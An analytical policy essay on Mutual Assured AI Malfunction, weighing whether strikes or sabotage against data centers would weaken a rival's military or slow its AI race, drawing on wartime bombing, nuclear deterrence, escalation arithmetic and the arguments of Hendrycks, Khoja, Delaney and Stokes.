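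A finished model takes further time to become military strength. Jacob Stokes, the former national security official who wants the United States to prepare for possible strikes on Chinese data centers, makes this point in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026). He argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs a wide variety of tasks at a human level, would not automatically make a country dominant. The country would have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do cost-effectively, and it might sometimes fail. If a developer is three months from finishing a model and the armed forces would need another year to put it to use, destroying the training site today would not reduce those forces' strength during the next 15 months.

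Inference is more like fuel, because an officer who relies on a model to sort satellite images loses its help as soon as the chips stop. The loss is even quicker than a loss of fuel because a model's future answers can't be stockpiled. But a model, unlike burned fuel, can be restored by running a copy elsewhere if chips are available. According to the Modern War Institute essay, running a finished model takes about half the power of a training facility, which makes a substitute site easier to find.

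AI systems that do research fall between the two. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) single out "intelligence recursion", their term for fully autonomous AI research and development, as the activity most worth deterring. The AI researchers would run on chips, so a strike on those chips would stop their work at once. But any weapons they might have designed would still have been some way off, so the strike would not weaken the rival's present forces.

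### What a strike would leave untouched

Nuclear weapons would survive an attack on data centers, because the states that own them have planned for much worse. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* lists some of their precautions, none of which depends on a commercial data center. Command systems have backups, and some bunkers lie 700 meters underground. British prime ministers write letters telling submarine commanders what to do if the government has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to help it retaliate even if its leaders were dead.

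The digital networks that connect leaders to their weapons are more exposed. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think a cyberattack might delay retaliation long enough for the attacker to destroy more of the weapons. But that would be an attack on nuclear command, not on AI compute.

A strike on compute is therefore not a disarming strike, meaning one that removes the victim's ability to retaliate. Under MAIM, it is partly meant to stop the rival from developing AI that could carry out a disarming strike later. Nobody knows whether AI could do this. The AI writer Leopold Aschenbrenner claims that superintelligent systems could find an enemy's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Lawfare's discussion of his claim leaves the question open but suggests that nuclear arsenals might prove quite resistant. Delaney doubts that such methods would work completely and thinks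 dozens of warheads might survive. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) takes the opposite view.

If nuclear arsenals would survive even a superintelligent opponent, a state that falls behind in AI could still deter an attack without bombing its rival's compute, and the case for striking would be much weaker. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that AGI would face many of the obstacles that already make decisive victory over a great power difficult, and that preventive war over AGI should be unlikely if policymakers accept this. But nuclear weapons might not protect a country if a rival lost control of its AI, which MAIM is also meant to prevent.

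The victim would also keep its ships, aircraft and missiles, and any copies of its models stored elsewhere. It could retaliate the same afternoon.

### Forces that rely on a central model

A strike on compute could immediately harm a military that relied on large models hosted in a few places for much of its planning, intelligence work and cyber operations. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) finds that more than half of US government agencies are adopting AI agents, which already manage logistics and detect cyber intrusions. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, expects data infrastructure to connect the Pentagon's aircraft, drones, space systems and missile defenses, according to Fortune (2026). A former Pentagon official quoted by AlterNet warns that one strike could completely cripple a government or weapons system that relied on a single data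 center.

Forces that depended on AI could lose capability within hours of a strike on their compute. Officers who used to plan supply convoys by hand might have moved to other jobs or lost the skill. If AI agents had also been guarding the military's networks, the attacker could follow up with cyberattacks that the agents would normally have caught.

A short outage can weaken a rival's power to retaliate if it comes at the right time. A strike on compute timed this way would resemble cutting a bridge before a ground offensive more than bombing a factory. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a tabletop exercise in which Chinese cyberattacks disrupted ports on the American West Coast for three to five days. Rail and air transport kept running, but even three days can matter when troops and munitions have to move. Yandex needed three weeks to restore its main services after the Ukrainian strikes,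 and an army could lose a battle in that time even if it later recovered every file.

How much an attack would weaken a military depends on what other compute it could use. If armed forces use 3 percent of a country's compute and an attack destroys 90 percent of the total, the remaining 10 percent is more than three times what the forces need. They would have first claim on it, as the German army had on trains. But classified work has to run at secure sites, and the Pentagon reportedly has little spare capacity there. The number of secure sites therefore matters more than the country's total compute. The Washington Times (2026) describes portable AI equipment that would make forces less dependent on any one building.

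The danger that striking compute would weaken a rival's power to retaliate is mostly in the future. The clearest military effect of the 2026 attacks on data centers was late pay in Tehran. The danger will grow as armed forces rely more on AI, but mainly for conventional operations. A country that lost some conventional strength would still have its nuclear weapons, and it might consider using them sooner because it would have fewer other ways to respond and would know less about what the enemy was doing.

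### Repeated attacks on a nuclear power

Bombing badly weakened German industry only after the Allies controlled the air and could keep bombing for months. The two sides were already fighting a total war, and Germany could not do similar damage to American factories. A nuclear-armed rival could destroy the attacker's cities at any point in such a campaign.

The campaign would also have to be long. At the growth rates used earlier for the recovery of AI compute, an attacker would have to destroy 90 percent of a country's compute four times to keep it from rising above its original level for 20 months. Each attack would carry some risk of nuclear retaliation, and the risks add up:

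chance of nuclear retaliation = 1 − (1 − risk per attack)^number of attacks

If each attack carried a 5 percent risk, four attacks would carry a 19 percent risk, and 22 attacks, the number the Allies made on Leuna, would carry a 68 percent risk. The 5 percent is only an illustration, and the real risk would change as the campaign went on, because leaders might get used to limited attacks or lose patience.

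Ukraine's campaign against Russian refineries suggests that the risk per attack can be low. Ukraine has heavily bombed a nuclear power's industry for more than a year, and Russia has not used nuclear weapons. But Ukraine was already defending itself against an invasion, and it has no nuclear weapons that Russia might feel pressure to destroy first. Two nuclear powers would each have to worry about a disarming strike. Delaney points out that nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct conflict.

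A single warning strike destroys little that the victim cannot replace within months, and it succeeds only if the victim's leaders decide to change course. The attacker can announce afterward that the attack is over, but in a long campaign it would have to keep finding rebuilt sites and suppressing air defenses. A disarming strike might also begin with attacks on air defenses, so the victim could not be sure which kind of attack it was facing.

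Even a strike meant as a warning could be mistaken for a more serious attack. According to Delaney, China apparently cannot launch a long-range missile attack that the United States would know was not nuclear. He also warns that an attack on AI infrastructure might seem more escalatory than intended, because that infrastructure is so closely tied to economic and military power. A data center that trains new models may also be running a model that military analysts use.

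### The reply from MAIM's defenders

Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as preemption and compare it with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. They do not propose a bombing campaign. The threat alone might be enough, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* makes the same claim about threatened cyberattacks.

If the threat failed, sabotage could start small. Hendrycks and Khoja note that even when the stakes are low, intelligence agencies spy on rivals' technology and military cyber units prepare to disrupt it. Each additional step would show growing alarm and a willingness to go further. A state that kept racing would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and its persistence would reveal its intentions.

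Proponents of sabotage hope only to delay the most dangerous projects for some years, until states can agree on a more stable arrangement that each can verify. Governments are unlikely to accept a voluntary halt if they cannot detect and stop cheating. Fear of sabotage would give them a reason to allow inspections of data centers or checks on chip locations. In this argument, even a few months' delay could be useful if the two sides spent it negotiating.

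Hendrycks and Khoja add that critics often blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. This is a fair reply to the objection that states might act on poor intelligence, since a frightened government could do that even without a theory of deterrence. But a government that had publicly threatened sabotage would find it harder to do nothing when it was unsure.

The plan to start with covert sabotage has two weaknesses. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, observes that cyber operations have rarely had broad, lasting strategic effects, partly because attackers struggled to predict the results. AI agents may make attackers more capable, but may also help defenders.

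The other weakness is that secrecy and signaling work against each other. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM does not depend on the victim knowing who attacked, because the risk of disruption deters either way. That may be true of the general threat, but a rival won't learn from early sabotage that it has gone too far if its engineers blame the failure on a software bug. If the attacker makes its responsibility clear, it gives up the deniability that kept the risk low.

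### Why a threatened state might keep going

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, object that a state loses its AI program whether it gives in or is sabotaged, so it may as well continue. A simple comparison shows when this is right. A state gains more from racing than from stopping if:

(1 − *p*) × *V* − *K* > *S*

Here *p* is the chance that sabotage defeats the project, *V* is the value of winning, *K* is the cost of the project and of any punishment, and *S* is the value of stopping. Suppose that *V* is 100 and *K* is 5. If the state gets nothing for stopping, it should race unless sabotage has at least a 95 percent chance of success. If stopping gets it a joint slowdown worth 30, a 65 percent chance is enough to deter it.

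Threats work much better when they come with an offer. Proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) expect rivals to take great risks because superintelligence could bring total dominance, but the same prospect gives the leading state a reason to accept a high risk of sabotage. Racing would be less attractive to that state if its leaders seriously feared losing control of the AI.

Deterrence also requires the rival to know what it must not do. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that the deterring state must clearly communicate a red line and credibly commit to punish a rival that crosses it, and that MAIM falls short of these conditions. Wildeford and Delaney add that a state could expand its AI program so gradually that no single step would seem to justify an attack.

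Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully autonomous AI research is a usable red line, and that in most projections superintelligence comes months or years after that point. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks the gap could be only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence does not need exact limits. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have not defined "sufficiently", and no rival has shown any interest in testing the limit.

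That example supports their point about ambiguity, but it weakens the case for MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney cite a similar American threat, from the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, as a reason China might not dare to attack US data centers at all. If the threat of nuclear retaliation has protected the American power grid from cyberattack, it may also protect American AI projects. Sabotage would have to be serious enough to delay a project but not serious enough to provoke a war, and neither side knows what level of sabotage would meet both conditions, or whether any would.

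### Delaney's odds

Delaney's 25 percent estimate for MAIM combines a 70 percent chance that China would feel threatened enough to act, a 60 percent chance that it would then attack effectively and a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. He says China watches American AI closely, but many influential people there doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence.

If China did feel threatened, it would have little reason to trust American promises, because no outside pressure could enforce them once the United States was dominant. But it might hold back from attacking because it feared escalation or hoped to catch up by stealing the model. Delaney thinks attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

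The United States might back down because avoiding nuclear war matters more to the American public than dominating in AI, and China might agree to slow down too. But hawks could present any concession as weakness, and the United States might continue developing AI in hardened or scattered data centers.

The three figures also imply a 17 percent chance that China would attack effectively and the United States would refuse to back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). An effective attack would therefore fail to produce American restraint about two times in five. Those cases need not lead to nuclear war, but they are the ones in which the attack would be most likely to grow from a warning into a campaign.

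Delaney accepts that someone who thinks an unchecked race would probably end in disaster might still support MAIM, taking on a higher risk of war to slow the race down. For those who prefer MAIM, he suggests building data centers in remote places, away from critical military and civilian sites, so that sabotage would kill fewer people and be less likely to escalate. This would be hard if the armed forces used the same data centers.

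### Stokes's case for preparing

In his CNAS report, Stokes considers the opposite situation, in which China might reach AGI first. He recommends that the United States hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. He also recommends preparing to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first, and setting up diplomatic channels on AI with both allies and China.

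Wilkins quotes Stokes as writing that a state that had fallen behind could try to sabotage the leader through infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation." According to the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, Stokes calls military strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

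There is a good case for the exercise, since a government that has never studied the option is more likely to misjudge it in a crisis. It would be most useful if it continued past the first strike, to the point where China had replaced its chips and Washington had to decide whether to attack again. The case for attacking is much weaker, partly because Stokes himself thinks that AGI might not bring dominance and that China's AI community pursues it less single-mindedly than Silicon Valley does.

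Preparing for strikes could also affect diplomacy. In May 2026 the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. If China learned of American plans to bomb its data centers, it might take the talks more seriously, as Hendrycks and Khoja would hope, or it might start hardening its sites.

### What the wartime record can answer

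Allied raids on Germany led it to put more effort into aircraft and oil, and they did not make Germans force their government to give in. This supports the critics who expect a country to put more effort into AI after an attack, at least while its leaders think they can still win.

But Germany had little to gain by holding back. The Allies had demanded unconditional surrender since January 1943, so Hitler could not have ended the bombing by agreeing to build fewer aircraft. Hendrycks and Khoja propose limited sabotage with an offer to negotiate, a combination that the bombing of Germany did not test.

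The bombing of Germany cannot show how a nuclear power would react, because Germany had no nuclear weapons. Iran, cited as an example of preemption, had none either. The war in Ukraine and the crises of the Cold War are better evidence of how a nuclear power might react. There is no historical evidence on whether AI could one day overcome nuclear deterrence, and much of the case for risking a strike depends on the answer.
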